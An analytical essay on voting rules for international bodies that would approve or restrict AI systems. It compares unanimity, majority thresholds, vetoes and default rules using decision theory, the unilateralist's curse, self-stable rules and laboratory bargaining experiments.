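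The committee should approve a system when those odds exceed the ratio of the harm an unsafe system does to the benefit a safe one brings. If the harm is up to 36 times the benefit, three approvals are enough. Between 36 and 576 times, the committee needs four, and between 576 and 9,216 times it needs all five. Above 9,216 times, even a unanimous vote is not enough evidence to approve the system. More or better reviewers could provide that evidence, but a higher threshold could not.

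In this model, approval depends on the margin of approvals over rejections, so a larger committee can approve with a smaller share of its votes. If an unsafe system does 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the best rule is five of five, ten of 15, or 53 of 101, a margin of five in each case. Sah and Stiglitz likewise show that, when members make both errors equally often, the best rule moves towards a simple majority as the committee grows.

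Adding reviewers can also reduce both mistakes at once. If reviewers err independently 20% of the time, requiring ten approvals out of 15 would let through about 0.01% of unsafe systems and block 6% of safe ones, while requiring five out of five would let through 0.03% and block 67%. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, show that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, could make nearly perfect decisions, but that cost prevents this. A large body loses this advantage if every member must approve. With 20 such reviewers, unanimity would block 99% of safe systems.

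### Reversing the default

All these figures are for a rule that keeps a system off the market until the committee approves it. Suppose instead that developers may release a system unless all five reviewers vote to prohibit it. An unsafe system then stays in use if even one reviewer wrongly thinks it safe, which happens 67% of the time. The committee would prohibit only 0.03% of safe systems.

These figures also apply to a rule that requires one approval out of five, because the two rules are equivalent. In general, requiring *m* votes out of *n* to prohibit a system is the same as requiring *n* − *m* + 1 votes to approve it. With five voters, requiring four votes to prohibit is the same as requiring two to approve. The default makes no difference only when the rule is a simple majority of an odd number of voters.

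A veto therefore restrains deployment when deployment requires approval, but protects it when deployment is allowed unless prohibited. A government that wants a veto for the sake of caution has to specify that it means a veto over approvals, because a veto over prohibitions would also let the developer's host government block them.

Delay adds to this effect. While reviewers argue, a system that needs approval has to wait, but a system that is allowed unless prohibited can spread. The slow decisions that come with unanimity therefore burden developers and their customers when approval is required, and people exposed to the risk when systems are allowed by default. Most existing powers over AI, including the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, resemble powers to prohibit.

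Bodies can change a default without changing the number of votes required. In World Trade Organization disputes, Forethought notes, members adopt the final ruling unless there is a consensus against it. Any one state, including the winner, can therefore ensure that a ruling is adopted, whereas under ordinary consensus any one state, including the loser, could block it. Some proposals for AI bodies use expiry dates to change the default for general rules.

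Even when a power is called a veto, approval can be the default if decision-makers deadlock. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes protected vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research, which universities and funders could create without a new treaty. When someone identifies a credible risk, such as military misuse, a group would decide collectively whether to apply the veto, with a right of appeal. If several members must agree before the veto applies, deadlock lets the transfer go ahead. The paper's mathematical model does not test such details because it assumes that restraint equals whatever level the veto enforces.

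### The unilateralist's curse

Without a common body, each developer decides for itself and one decision to release is enough, so the rule is again one approval out of *n*. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many harmful releases even if every developer cares only about the common good.

In their model, *N* agents each independently estimate the value of an initiative and act if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the initiative's true value is −1 and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. Someone then acts about half the time with four agents and 97% of the time with 20. This happens even though no agent is reckless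 or biased, because the most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead.

The curse matters most when nobody can undo the action, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and others copy them. It also weakens any approval body that covers only some developers or competes with another approval body. If a company can take a rejected system to a second panel of five, and either panel may approve by majority, the chance of approving an unsafe system rises from 5.8% to 11%.

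Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one agent can block an initiative. Their examples include Security Council vetoes, though they acknowledge that many of those reflect national interests. With the same scatter of estimates, five members who can each block a measure worth +1 would stop it 58% of the time. Giving every state a veto over new AI rules would produce too few good rules, for the same reason that letting each developer decide alone whether to release produces too many bad systems.

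They suggest that the agents share their evidence. If that is not possible, each agent can act only when its estimate is well above zero, because its choice matters only when all the others have decided against acting. In their example, the threshold should be 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. An agent that can block an action should make the opposite adjustment and object less readily. Alternatively, the agents can agree to follow a majority vote, which does well in the model because one extreme estimate cannot decide the outcome on its own.

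Someone must then decide who votes. A vote among only those able to act leaves out the other people the action affects. It also leaves out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop, which tilts the result towards release. Bostrom and colleagues add that a country has a weak claim to a vote if it takes part but will go ahead whatever the result.

Bostrom and colleagues take seriously a historical objection to their principle of conformity. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the documents secret. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the historical record as evidence against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse helped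 offset that bias.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since later trials can catch the dangers. He argues that the curse matters more for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. This suggests that drug research and political leaks, where others can still correct a lone actor's mistake, are weak evidence about the harm from an AI release that nobody could reverse.

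Developers' own interests add a different problem. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to deploy a system that could harm both equally, whichever of them released it. Each developer compares deploying now with letting its rival go first. The shared catastrophe counts equally in both options and cancels out, so a worse catastrophe gives neither developer a reason to wait. The result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that coming second is worth almost nothing.

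Better information would remove the curse but not Tan's race, in which both developers may know that deployment is premature. Tan proposes making the developer that deploys liable for the harm, or making the winner share the prize. An approval rule would also help if it bound both developers, because neither would then fear that the other would deploy first.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

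The committee figures assume independent reviewers who vote honestly on their own evidence and want the same outcome. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time for five reviewers with a 20% error rate. Each cell gives the share of unsafe systems that pass, then the share of safe systems that fail.

| | Three of five | Four of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, honest reviewers | 5.8% / 5.8% | 0.7% / 26% | 0.03% / 67% |
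| All rely on one test in half of cases | 13% / 13% | 10% / 23% | 10% / 44% |
| Reviewers vote strategically | 5.8% / 5.8% | 4.4% / 20% | 11% / 37% |
| One reviewer always rejects | 2.7% / 18% | 0.2% / 59% | 0% / 100% |
| One reviewer always approves | 18% / 2.7% | 2.7% / 18% | 0.2% / 59% |

Shared blind spots weaken the case for unanimity the most. In the second row, all five reviewers read the same test report half the time, and the report is wrong 20% of the time. When it is wrong, they all make the same mistake, and no threshold can catch it. If nine in ten systems are safe beforehand, five approvals put the odds of safety at 51 to 1, compared with 9,216 to 1 if the reviewers' errors were independent. Government reviewers who all depend on the developer's own safety tests would be in this position.

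Sharing information can also help if reviewers bring different evidence to the discussion. Sah and Stiglitz assume that members report only a yes or a no, which leaves out how sure each one is. In the example from Bostrom and colleagues, a majority vote among five would wrongly approve an initiative worth −1 about 3% of the time, compared with about 1% if the five averaged their estimates. The gain disappears if everyone copies the first speaker.

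Strategic voting arises because a vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally common, and that approving an unsafe system is as bad as rejecting a safe one. Under unanimity, the vote of a reviewer who sees a warning sign changes the result only if the other four approve. If those four approvals are honest, they put the odds that the system is safe at 256 to 1. The warning lowers the odds only to 64 to 1, so the reviewer votes yes.

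The others can reason the same way, which makes their approvals less informative. In equilibrium, a reviewer who sees a warning still approves 56% of the time. Unanimity then lets through more unsafe systems than a three-of-five rule and also blocks more safe ones. The incentive to approve despite a warning disappears when an unsafe system would do enough harm to justify unanimity, because the reviewer then does better to vote no. Laboratory experiments can test whether people actually reason this way.

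Reviewers with interests of their own weaken the test more directly. A government might approve whatever its own companies submit, or reject whatever a rival's companies submit. If one of five reviewers always approves and another always rejects, a three-of-five rule requires approval from two of the other three, and both error rates rise to about 10%. Under unanimity, the reviewer that always rejects blocks everything, or trades its approval for something else, such as access to the model. This is the holdout problem that Buchanan and Tullock describe.

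The rule may also change what developers submit. Sah and Stiglitz note that the mix of projects depends partly on how likely each type is to win approval. A lenient committee may attract riskier systems, while a strict one may lead developers to test more carefully or to move to a country outside the agreement. The share of unsafe systems would then change with the threshold, although the calculations treat it as fixed.

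A body could deal with obvious conflicts of interest by barring the developer's home state from voting, much as a party to a dispute must abstain in some Security Council votes. Barring declared rivals too would remove more of the bias. But the barred states may include those that control most of the chips and models, and they could use their de facto vetoes to block a decision taken without them.

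## Why a voting rule is hard to change from within

Buchanan and Tullock noticed that a group needs a rule for choosing its voting rule, but they set the problem aside and concentrated on unanimous consent. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules.

### Self-stable rules

Barberà and Jackson call a voting rule *self-stable* if no alternative rule can get enough votes to replace it under the existing rule. If a decision needs *s* votes, this means every alternative has fewer than *s* supporters. The table applies this definition to nine states that use one rule for all decisions, including changes to the rule.

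| Rule in force | States that must prefer the same alternative to replace it | States that can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 5 | 5 |
| Seven of nine | 7 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 |

When nine states decide by unanimity, including on the voting rule itself, one state can block a change to a seven-of-nine rule even if the other eight want it. Under a seven-of-nine rule, any seven states that agree on a replacement can adopt it. High decision thresholds are therefore easier to adopt than to abandon. For example, five states could replace a five-of-nine rule with unanimity, but all nine would then have to agree to go back.

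Members also cannot lower the threshold just to pass a measure it is blocking. If six states favour a measure that needs seven votes, the three opponents will also vote against a six-vote rule, as State 20 would in the earlier example. In Barberà and Jackson's model, a vote on the rule can make a difference only if members hold it before they know which side of the next issue they will take.

### Which members want a high threshold

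Each member in the model favours change on a future issue with some probability, independently of the others. It cares equally about passing changes it favours and blocking changes it opposes. To compare thresholds, it considers each possible split of the votes and works out which side it would probably be on.

Members that are more likely than the others to favour change want a lower threshold, regardless of how often they favour it. Nine states that each support only one proposal in a hundred all prefer a simple majority, because in any split each is more likely to be in the larger group.

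By the same reasoning, a state prefers unanimity to an eight-of-nine rule only if it would probably be the lone objector when exactly eight states favour a change, since the two rules give different results only in those cases. If the other eight each oppose one proposal in ten, the ninth prefers unanimity only if it opposes more than about 47% of proposals. If two states are equally reluctant, neither is likely enough to be the lone objector, so both prefer eight of nine.

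Unequal stakes change this result. If nine identical states each lose more than eight times as much from a change they oppose as they gain from one they support, all of them prefer unanimity. A government that hosts a leading AI developer may expect to lose far more from international limits on that developer that it opposes than it would gain from limits it supports.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five members want a threshold of two votes, one wants three and one wants four. If the threshold is three, the first three members lower it to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it again. If a group allows only thresholds above half the votes, at least one self-stable rule always exists.

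### A separate threshold for changing the rules

Barberà and Jackson's remedy is to set one threshold for ordinary decisions and a higher one for changing that threshold. A simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change that rule, is self-stable in every group because there is always at least one member that does not want to raise the ordinary threshold and at least one that does not want to lower it.

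Requiring a two-thirds vote to change a voting rule gives the rule weaker protection. In one example, 11 of 16 members want ordinary decisions to need less than a simple majority, and 11 votes are just enough to reach two-thirds.

Requiring unanimity to change the rule for ordinary decisions makes a body less flexible, because the rule stays in place until all members agree to replace it, even if it works badly. The requirement preserves majority voting in a body that starts with it, but can also lock in unanimity. The model does not include the benefits of being able to amend a rule, so it cannot be used to judge how much rigidity a body should accept.

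The European Union's draft constitution of 2003 let national leaders move a policy area from unanimity to qualified majority voting, but only by a unanimous decision.

A high voting threshold offers little protection if members can change it under a lower one. School bonds in California used to need approval from two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%.

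### When an outvoted state will comply

Barberà and Jackson assume that members carry out whatever the vote decides, but international bodies usually cannot force them to. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which rules can last when states comply only if they gain from it.

In one model, states face a series of proposals for joint action, and each action works only if every member takes part. Some members would gain from each action and others would lose, and each member knows only whether it would gain or lose itself. The members vote, and then each decides whether to take part. If anyone defects, cooperation ends for good.

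If the states decided only once, majority voting would fail, because an outvoted state would have no reason to take part. Unanimity would still work, since it never asks a state to act against its own interest. When decisions recur, the outvoted state compares what it saves by defecting now with what it would lose later. It complies if

L ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × U,

where *L* is its loss from complying and *U* is the average gain it expects from each later decision. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next decision relative to the present one.

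Suppose nine states vote on an action from which each supporter gains 1 and each opponent loses 3. The best threshold is then seven. Seven supporters gain 7 in total and the two opponents lose 6, but with six supporters the three opponents lose 9. If each state independently supports 80% of proposals, a seven-of-nine rule gives each state an average of 0.34 per decision, compared with 0.13 under unanimity. But an outvoted state will accept a loss of 3 only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.90. Less patient states can sustain only unanimity, which gives them less than half as much.

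An eight-of-nine rule would not be a workable compromise, because the outvoted state would still lose 3 by complying and would expect slightly less from future decisions. Maggi and Morelli show more generally that if the best majority rule cannot last, no other majority rule can, and only unanimity remains.

They name several conditions that help majority voting last:

- **Stable governments and frequent decisions.** Suppose a state gives something a year away 80% of the weight it gives the present. In the example, majority voting fails if the body takes one decision a year (δ = 0.80) but lasts if it takes four (δ = 0.95).
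- **Similar interests.** If the nine states all take the same side on half of the issues, the δ they need falls from 0.90 to 0.84. Similar states might seem better suited to unanimity, since they often agree anyway. But they also gain more from cooperation, so they have more to lose by defecting.
- **Low stakes.** If δ is 0.92, future cooperation is worth 3.9, so an outvoted state would accept a loss of 3 but not a loss of 5. A body in this position does best with majority voting on technical matters and unanimity on sensitive ones.
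- **Payments.** The majority can compensate outvoted states, but this has limits. Supporters may refuse to pay, and some may vote no in the hope of being compensated. If states are impatient enough, only unanimity lasts even with payments.

For AI, these conditions suggest that majority voting could last for updates to a testing standard but not for an order to stop a leading company's training run. Majority voting on such orders would be even harder to sustain if the company's home government believed that the run would give it a lasting lead, because it would then expect to need the other states less.

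A threat to end all cooperation if one state defects may not be believable, since the remaining states would also suffer. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the defector instead, which would deter defection just as much. That works if the others can manage without the defector, but they might not be able to if it hosts the main AI developers.

Their model also treats all states as equal in advance. They expect, but do not prove, that powerful states would be harder to bind because they have less to lose if the body breaks up. The best lasting rule might then give vetoes only to those states. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) develops a related model in which the best rule gives states unequal voting weights. In some cases, these weights resemble voting power in the United Nations.

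### Acting outside the body

A state's *outside option* is what it can obtain without the body's agreement. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) examines how outside options affect trade talks, where consensus gives every government the same formal veto. Powerful states bring pressure from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" the process. Steinberg finds that governments bargained within the rules to launch trade rounds, but used bargaining based on power to close them and create binding law.

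At the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement and joined the new organisation, which carried more obligations. Developing countries could still refuse to join, but their veto could no longer preserve their old terms with the two largest markets.

A veto is also less useful to a member that cannot withstand pressure to drop it. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) makes this point and recommends that members keep seeking consensus but with a vote visibly available, so that an open rule would replace some of the hidden weighting of members' influence.

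Outside options matter in the Security Council too, as the political scientist Erik Voeten argued in a 2001 article. Suppose the Council is deciding how far to intervene in a country, on a scale from 0 (the status quo) to 100. One permanent member prefers 20 and another prefers 80. If intervention requires a resolution, the reluctant member will accept at most 40, which is as far from 20 as the status quo is. Now suppose the other member can intervene alone at 80, but acting without the Council's approval is as bad for it as a result 15 points from its preferred level. It will then accept any resolution at 65 or above, and the reluctant member will accept any resolution below 80. The veto still helps the reluctant member, but by no more than those 15 points.

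Voeten's article starts from the rise in cooperation through the Council after the Cold War, when the United States could more easily act without it. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applies the argument to Syria, where Russia agreed to a plan to remove the government's chemical weapons after the United States threatened air strikes. But an outside option does not guarantee agreement. In 2003 the United States and its allies failed to win a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq and invaded anyway.

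### How a threat to leave can loosen a veto

A coalition can use its outside option to change the voting rule. In the earlier four-state example, a three-of-four rule would let the other three move policy from 30 to 40, leaving State 20 ten points worse off. Suppose they threaten to leave and form their own body unless State 20 accepts the lower threshold. State 20 should accept if membership is worth more than ten points to it, for instance because members share chips or safety research.

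The threat works only if the others would really leave. State 35 gains at most five points from a stricter policy. If it would lose more than that without State 20 as a partner, it will stay, and the coalition will fall apart. This is likely if State 20 makes most of the world's advanced chips, because that gives it a de facto veto, which helps it keep its formal one.

Slapin's point about vetoes and exit therefore has a counterpart for majority voting, which weakens when the outvoted states can leave cheaply.

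### Majority rule with a veto option

The reforms discussed so far take a veto away from someone. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) proposes a reform that lets every member keep theirs. Members may vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if at least *k* members vote yes and nobody vetoes it. A member can therefore oppose a proposal without stopping it, which neither unanimity nor consensus allows.

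Separating the veto from the vote addresses strategic voting in committees. Under unanimity, a member with weak evidence against a measure may vote yes because its no vote alone would block the measure, and its evidence is then lost. With a separate veto, the member can vote no without blocking the measure, and the vote count decides.

Bouton and colleagues illustrate this with three members who want the same outcome. The proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each member has a piece of evidence that is right two times out of three. Under unanimity, the group chooses correctly about 65% of the time. With the veto option and a majority of two, it chooses correctly 74% of the time, the best that their combined evidence allows.

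The gain is larger for the earlier panel of five reviewers who vote strategically. Replacing unanimity with a veto option and three required approvals cuts the share of unsafe systems that pass from 11% to 5.8%, and the share of safe ones that fail from 37% to 5.8%. This calculation is for the case where both mistakes are equally harmful. If unsafe systems did much more harm, the panel should require more approvals. Bouton and colleagues prove that some value of *k* makes the best use of the evidence whenever members agree on how to weigh the two mistakes.

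Each member keeps the power to block, so the change cannot make any member worse off, even one that already knows its own interests and evidence. The paper therefore predicts little resistance. In Barberà and Jackson's terms, unanimity could lose to this alternative even in a vote that requires unanimity.

Some bodies already use similar rules. In the Security Council, an abstention is not a veto, and between 1946 and 1997 the Council adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without all five permanent members voting in favour. In EU foreign policy, abstentions block a decision only if the abstaining governments make up more than a third of the member states or represent more than a third of the population.

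This reform would not end a deadlock over interests. State 20 understands the evidence but dislikes stricter rules, so it would use the veto option. Members might also keep voting as they did under unanimity, which is a second equilibrium in the model. The requirement for *k* yes votes could also block some texts that now pass by consensus, because silence would no longer count toward adoption.

Members would not need the new rule if they shared their evidence honestly before voting, but Bouton and colleagues doubt that governments reliably do so. They note that the Security Council made key decisions before the 1994 Rwandan genocide without seeing intelligence about militia training and weapons caches. They also tested their rule against unanimity in the laboratory and found strong support for their rule.

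### Predictions about reform

These theories lead to predictions that the history of older bodies can test:

- If changing the threshold requires unanimity or consensus, one member that expects to lose from the change can stall it, however many others support it.
- Members are more likely to lower a threshold before they know which decisions it will affect. Attempts to lower it in order to pass a particular blocked measure will usually fail.
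- Bodies will adopt majority voting for technical matters before sensitive ones. Where they use it on sensitive matters, outvoted states will more often refuse to comply.
- Majority voting will last longer in bodies that decide often and whose members have stable governments and similar interests.
- A threat to leave will win a lower threshold when the objector needs the body more than the body needs the objector. It will fail against a state whose money, chips or compliance the others cannot replace.
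- Reforms that let members oppose or abstain without blocking will meet less resistance than reforms that remove a veto.
- Maggi and Morelli predict that growing bodies may move from unanimity to majority voting but never back. Self-stability suggests the opposite where a simple majority can change the rule, since a majority can then adopt unanimity but cannot undo it.

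## Laboratory experiments on vetoes and thresholds

Nobody can observe what a government really wants, which is one reason Ganghof doubted the tests of veto player theory. Experimenters largely avoid this problem because they pay participants for particular outcomes, which gives them a good idea of what the participants want. They can also change the voting rule and keep everything else the same. In some experiments, participants bargain over money and their interests conflict. In others, they judge uncertain evidence and usually want the same answer.

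### Bargaining under unanimity and majority rule

Most of the bargaining experiments use a game that Baron and Ferejohn devised in 1989. A group must divide a sum of money. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the group votes on it. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and a new round begins.

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, ran this game with 48 Oxford students in groups of three. Each group started with £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. Half the students played under majority rule (two votes of three) and half under unanimity. Everyone played 15 games with changing partners and was paid £4 plus their earnings from one game picked at random, taking home £10.30 on average.

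In theory, no proposal should fail. A member who rejects an offer can expect a third of the remaining 90%, or 30% of the original sum. A proposer should therefore offer 30% to each other member whose vote is needed, and keep 70% under majority rule or 40% under unanimity.

In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Much of this gap arises because unanimity required both members other than the proposer to vote yes, while majority rule required only one. If those two members decided independently, a 70% pass rate means that each voted yes about 84% of the time.

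Students also bargained harder when they had a veto. Under unanimity, they rejected 64% of offers at the level they should accept in theory, compared with 48% under majority rule. Above that level, they accepted about 90% of offers under both rules.

Miller and Vanberg argue that bargaining was tougher under unanimity because nobody risked being excluded. Under majority rule, proposers learned to seek only one other vote, and in the last ten games more than three-quarters of proposals gave somebody nothing. Rejecting a poor offer could therefore lead to a worse one. Under unanimity every vote was needed, so holding out was safer.

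Students who held out gained little, however. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could check, students who had rejected offers averaging 28% of the sum were offered an average of 32% in the next round. But the sum had shrunk from £20 to £18, so the new offers were worth only about 16 pence more, while the group lost £2.

Delay also cost little on average. First-round failures would destroy about 3% of the money under unanimity and 1.3% under majority rule. In return, almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30%. A cautious student who did not know who would be left out might well have accepted the larger loss from delay. The choice would be harder if the money shrank faster.

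The sample was small, and Miller and Vanberg warn that their test of the difference in pass rates may overstate its significance. Their later experiment, reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), supports the result, with more delay under unanimity in both small and large groups. Larger groups more often failed to agree under either rule, but the extra delay from unanimity did not grow with group size, although Buchanan and Tullock had expected it to. This is somewhat reassuring for large bodies, but laboratory groups are far smaller than a conference of 128 states.

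Students in the 2013 experiment could not talk, so they could bargain only by rejecting offers. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes a version in which participants could talk before anyone made a proposal. Groups talked for longer under unanimity, even though every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without a deal and leave members with fallback payments worth less in total than the sum on offer.

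### When a quick deal is a bad deal

Delay is wasteful in these games because the money shrinks over time. When the money would grow with waiting, majority rule can instead lead players to agree too early. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* credits Eraslan and Merlo with proving this.

Suppose three members can divide £100 now or £140 in the next round. Each expects about £47 from waiting. Under majority rule, the proposer can offer £47 to one partner and keep £53, so both prefer to settle now. The third member gets nothing, and the group gives up £40. Under unanimity, £100 is not enough to give each member £47, so they wait.

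An AI body could face the same choice when it expects better evidence about a risk. A majority that gains from deciding early may not consider what the others would gain from waiting.

### A veto for one member

Unanimity gives every member a veto. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied groups of three in which only one member had a veto, so a proposal needed a majority that included that member. They also varied the cost of delay. Sung (2007), in *Essays on veto bargaining games*, describes "urgent" committees that lost 50% of the money after a failed proposal and "non-urgent" committees that lost 5%.

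The theory shows why urgency should matter. Let δ be the fraction of the money left after a failure, *v* the veto player's expected share, and *w* the share that each of the other two expects. A third of the time the veto player proposes, and buys one vote for δ*w*. The rest of the time someone else proposes and has to pay the veto player δ*v*. So

v = ⅓(1 − δw) + ⅔δv.

Since the shares add up to 1 (*v* + 2*w* = 1), this gives

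v = (2 − δ) / (6 − 5δ).

The veto player should expect 84% of the money in a non-urgent committee (δ = 0.95) and 43% in an urgent one (δ = 0.5), not far above the 33% that each member would expect without a veto. If delay does not reduce the value of the money, the veto player gets everything. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) derives a similarly extreme result, in which members without a veto earn nothing, and considers deadlines and extra members without a veto as ways to reduce the veto player's power.

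These shares are probably too high as forecasts, because students in such games usually divide money more evenly than the theory predicts. Veto players did receive larger shares, as the theory predicts. Committees with a veto player also took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one.

The veto was most valuable when its holder was also the proposer, which fits Tsebelis's point about agenda control. It also helped veto players when someone else proposed, because the proposer had to offer them enough to get their vote.

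Most of these games start afresh each time, whereas a decision by an international body usually becomes the status quo for the next one. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* models the latter case and shows that the veto player eventually gets almost everything, whatever the starting division.

Suppose any two of three members can pass a proposal unless A vetoes it, and the money is split 34, 33 and 33 among A, B and C. A can offer a split of 60, 40 and 0, which B prefers, then 85, 0 and 15, which C prefers, and then 95, 5 and 0, which B prefers. Each partner gains when it votes for the new split, and A can block any proposal to reverse these changes. In the model, members who care more about the future slow this process but do not stop it. Limiting the veto player's control of the agenda also slows it.

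### Voting against one's own evidence

Even when reviewers all want the same outcome, one who sees a warning sign may vote yes under unanimity, because that vote matters only if all the others approve, as the five-reviewer example showed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded in 1998 that unanimous juries would therefore convict innocent people more often than juries that decide by majority.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with coloured balls. One jar holds mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. The computer or experimenter secretly picks a jar, each group member sees one ball from it, and the group votes on which jar it is. Everyone earns more if the group is right.

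Some participants voted against their own ball under unanimity, as the theory predicts. But the laboratory juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain their data with a model in which people make errors more often when the errors reduce their payoff only slightly.

A later experiment, *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), shows how this happens. It put students at the University of Bonn into groups of nine. In the main setting, 70% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 70% of those in the red jar were red. Blue stood for a change and red for the status quo, so under unanimity a single vote for red blocked the change.

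In theory, 77% of students who saw a red ball should have voted for blue, but only 53% did. Many students seemed to follow a fixed habit: 31% blocked every time they saw a red ball, and 41% never did. If everyone had followed the theory, groups would have adopted 20% of bad changes and blocked 48% of good ones. In practice, they adopted almost no bad changes and blocked roughly three-quarters of the good ones.

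This suggests that, on a panel that approves AI systems, strategic voting weakens unanimity less than the theory implies. A few reviewers who report what they see are enough to stop an unsafe system, but they also stop many safe ones.

### Testing a separate veto

Bouton and colleagues ran this experiment mainly to test their reform, which lets members vote no without vetoing. They compared it with unanimity, majority rule and a relabelled version of the same reform. Each of the 48 sessions had 18 students, who played 50 rounds. A correct decision earned each member €2.50 and a wrong one €0.25, and the experimenters paid for five randomly chosen rounds.

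In a second setting, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30% of the balls in the red jar were red. A red ball was therefore 30 times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one. Eight blue balls are only about 16 times as likely to come from the blue jar, so one red ball should outweigh them and block the change.

The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the second half of the rounds, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

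| Rule | Both colours equally informative | One red ball should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% (9.9%) | 29.3% (24.2%) |
| Unanimity | 38.3% (34.0%) | 10.0% (6.3%) |
| Majority with a separate veto | 12.7% (9.9%) | 13.3% (6.3%) |
| The same rule, relabelled | 36.3% (9.9%) | 15.7% (6.3%) |

Even a perfect group would make some mistakes, because the balls sometimes point to the wrong jar. This happens 9.9% of the time in the first setting. Groups with the separate veto came close to that minimum, making about a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity. Students who saw a red ball voted no without vetoing 94.5% of the time and vetoed only 2.3% of the time.

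In the second setting, majority rule did badly because the majority could outvote the one member with decisive evidence. Unanimity and the separate veto both did much better, with no statistically significant difference between them. An approval panel would be in this position if it relied on a safety test that almost never gives a false alarm. A veto is then useful even if every reviewer is honest and wants the same thing.

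The last row of the table shows that ballot labels can change how people vote. Under the relabelled rule, students chose between "blue", "abstain" and "red", where "red" was a veto and "abstain" expressed disagreement without blocking. The rule was logically identical, but 28% of those who saw a red ball now vetoed, and the advantage over unanimity disappeared. Permanent members of the Security Council face a similar ballot.

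Bouton and colleagues doubt that labels would mislead experienced voters such as Security Council members. A new panel of technical reviewers might have less experience, so a form with separate boxes for "no" and "veto" would be an easy precaution.

The experiment did not include members who liked the status quo for reasons of their own. Bouton and colleagues argue from theory that such members would not change the comparison between the two rules, because they would block under either rule.

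### Discussion before the vote

Students in the ball experiments at Bonn could not discuss what they had seen. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared groups that could talk before voting with groups that could not. The groups voted under simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and the experiment varied whether members wanted the same outcome or had conflicting interests.

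Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different results, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion improved the results under every rule and made the differences between the rules much smaller. So the large advantage of the separate veto over unanimity might shrink if members could first tell each other what they had seen.

Theory gives a reason to expect discussion to narrow the differences between voting rules when members want the same thing, because they can share their evidence honestly, agree on the best choice and vote for it under any rule. If members weigh the two kinds of mistake differently enough, theory predicts that they will not share evidence honestly. For example, a reviewer who cares most about blocking unsafe systems may keep quiet about a reassuring test result. As Bouton and colleagues note, Goeree and Yariv found that discussion narrowed the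 differences between rules even where theory predicts it would not.

When time spent in discussion costs money, unanimity also makes talks longer. Two bodies with different thresholds could therefore reach similar decisions, but one could take much longer.

### Students and governments

The structure of the bargaining games is probably a bigger problem than the use of students playing for a few pounds, who may bargain differently from diplomats. In the games, a failed proposal shrinks the money for everyone, and no member can end up with a loss. A government that is content with the status quo, however, may lose nothing from years of delay. The games therefore show that unanimity slows agreement even among people who all want a deal, and they probably understate how often it prevents agreement among states that do not all want one. The pass rates also do not apply to diplomacy, because negotiators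 usually withdraw drafts that would fail.

Laboratory outcomes are also final, so when Miller and Vanberg's students left one member with nothing, as they often did under majority rule, that member had to accept it. A state in the same position could refuse to comply or leave the body, as Maggi and Morelli's model allows. The experiments therefore overstate how effective majority rule would be for an order against a country that hosts a leading AI developer.

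Repeated meetings could make unanimous agreement easier or harder to reach. Students changed partners in each game, so they could not build a reputation or return a favour. Diplomats who deal with each other for years can trade support on one issue for support on another, which should make agreement easier. But a government may also hold out longer on a small matter to show that it will not give way on a large one.

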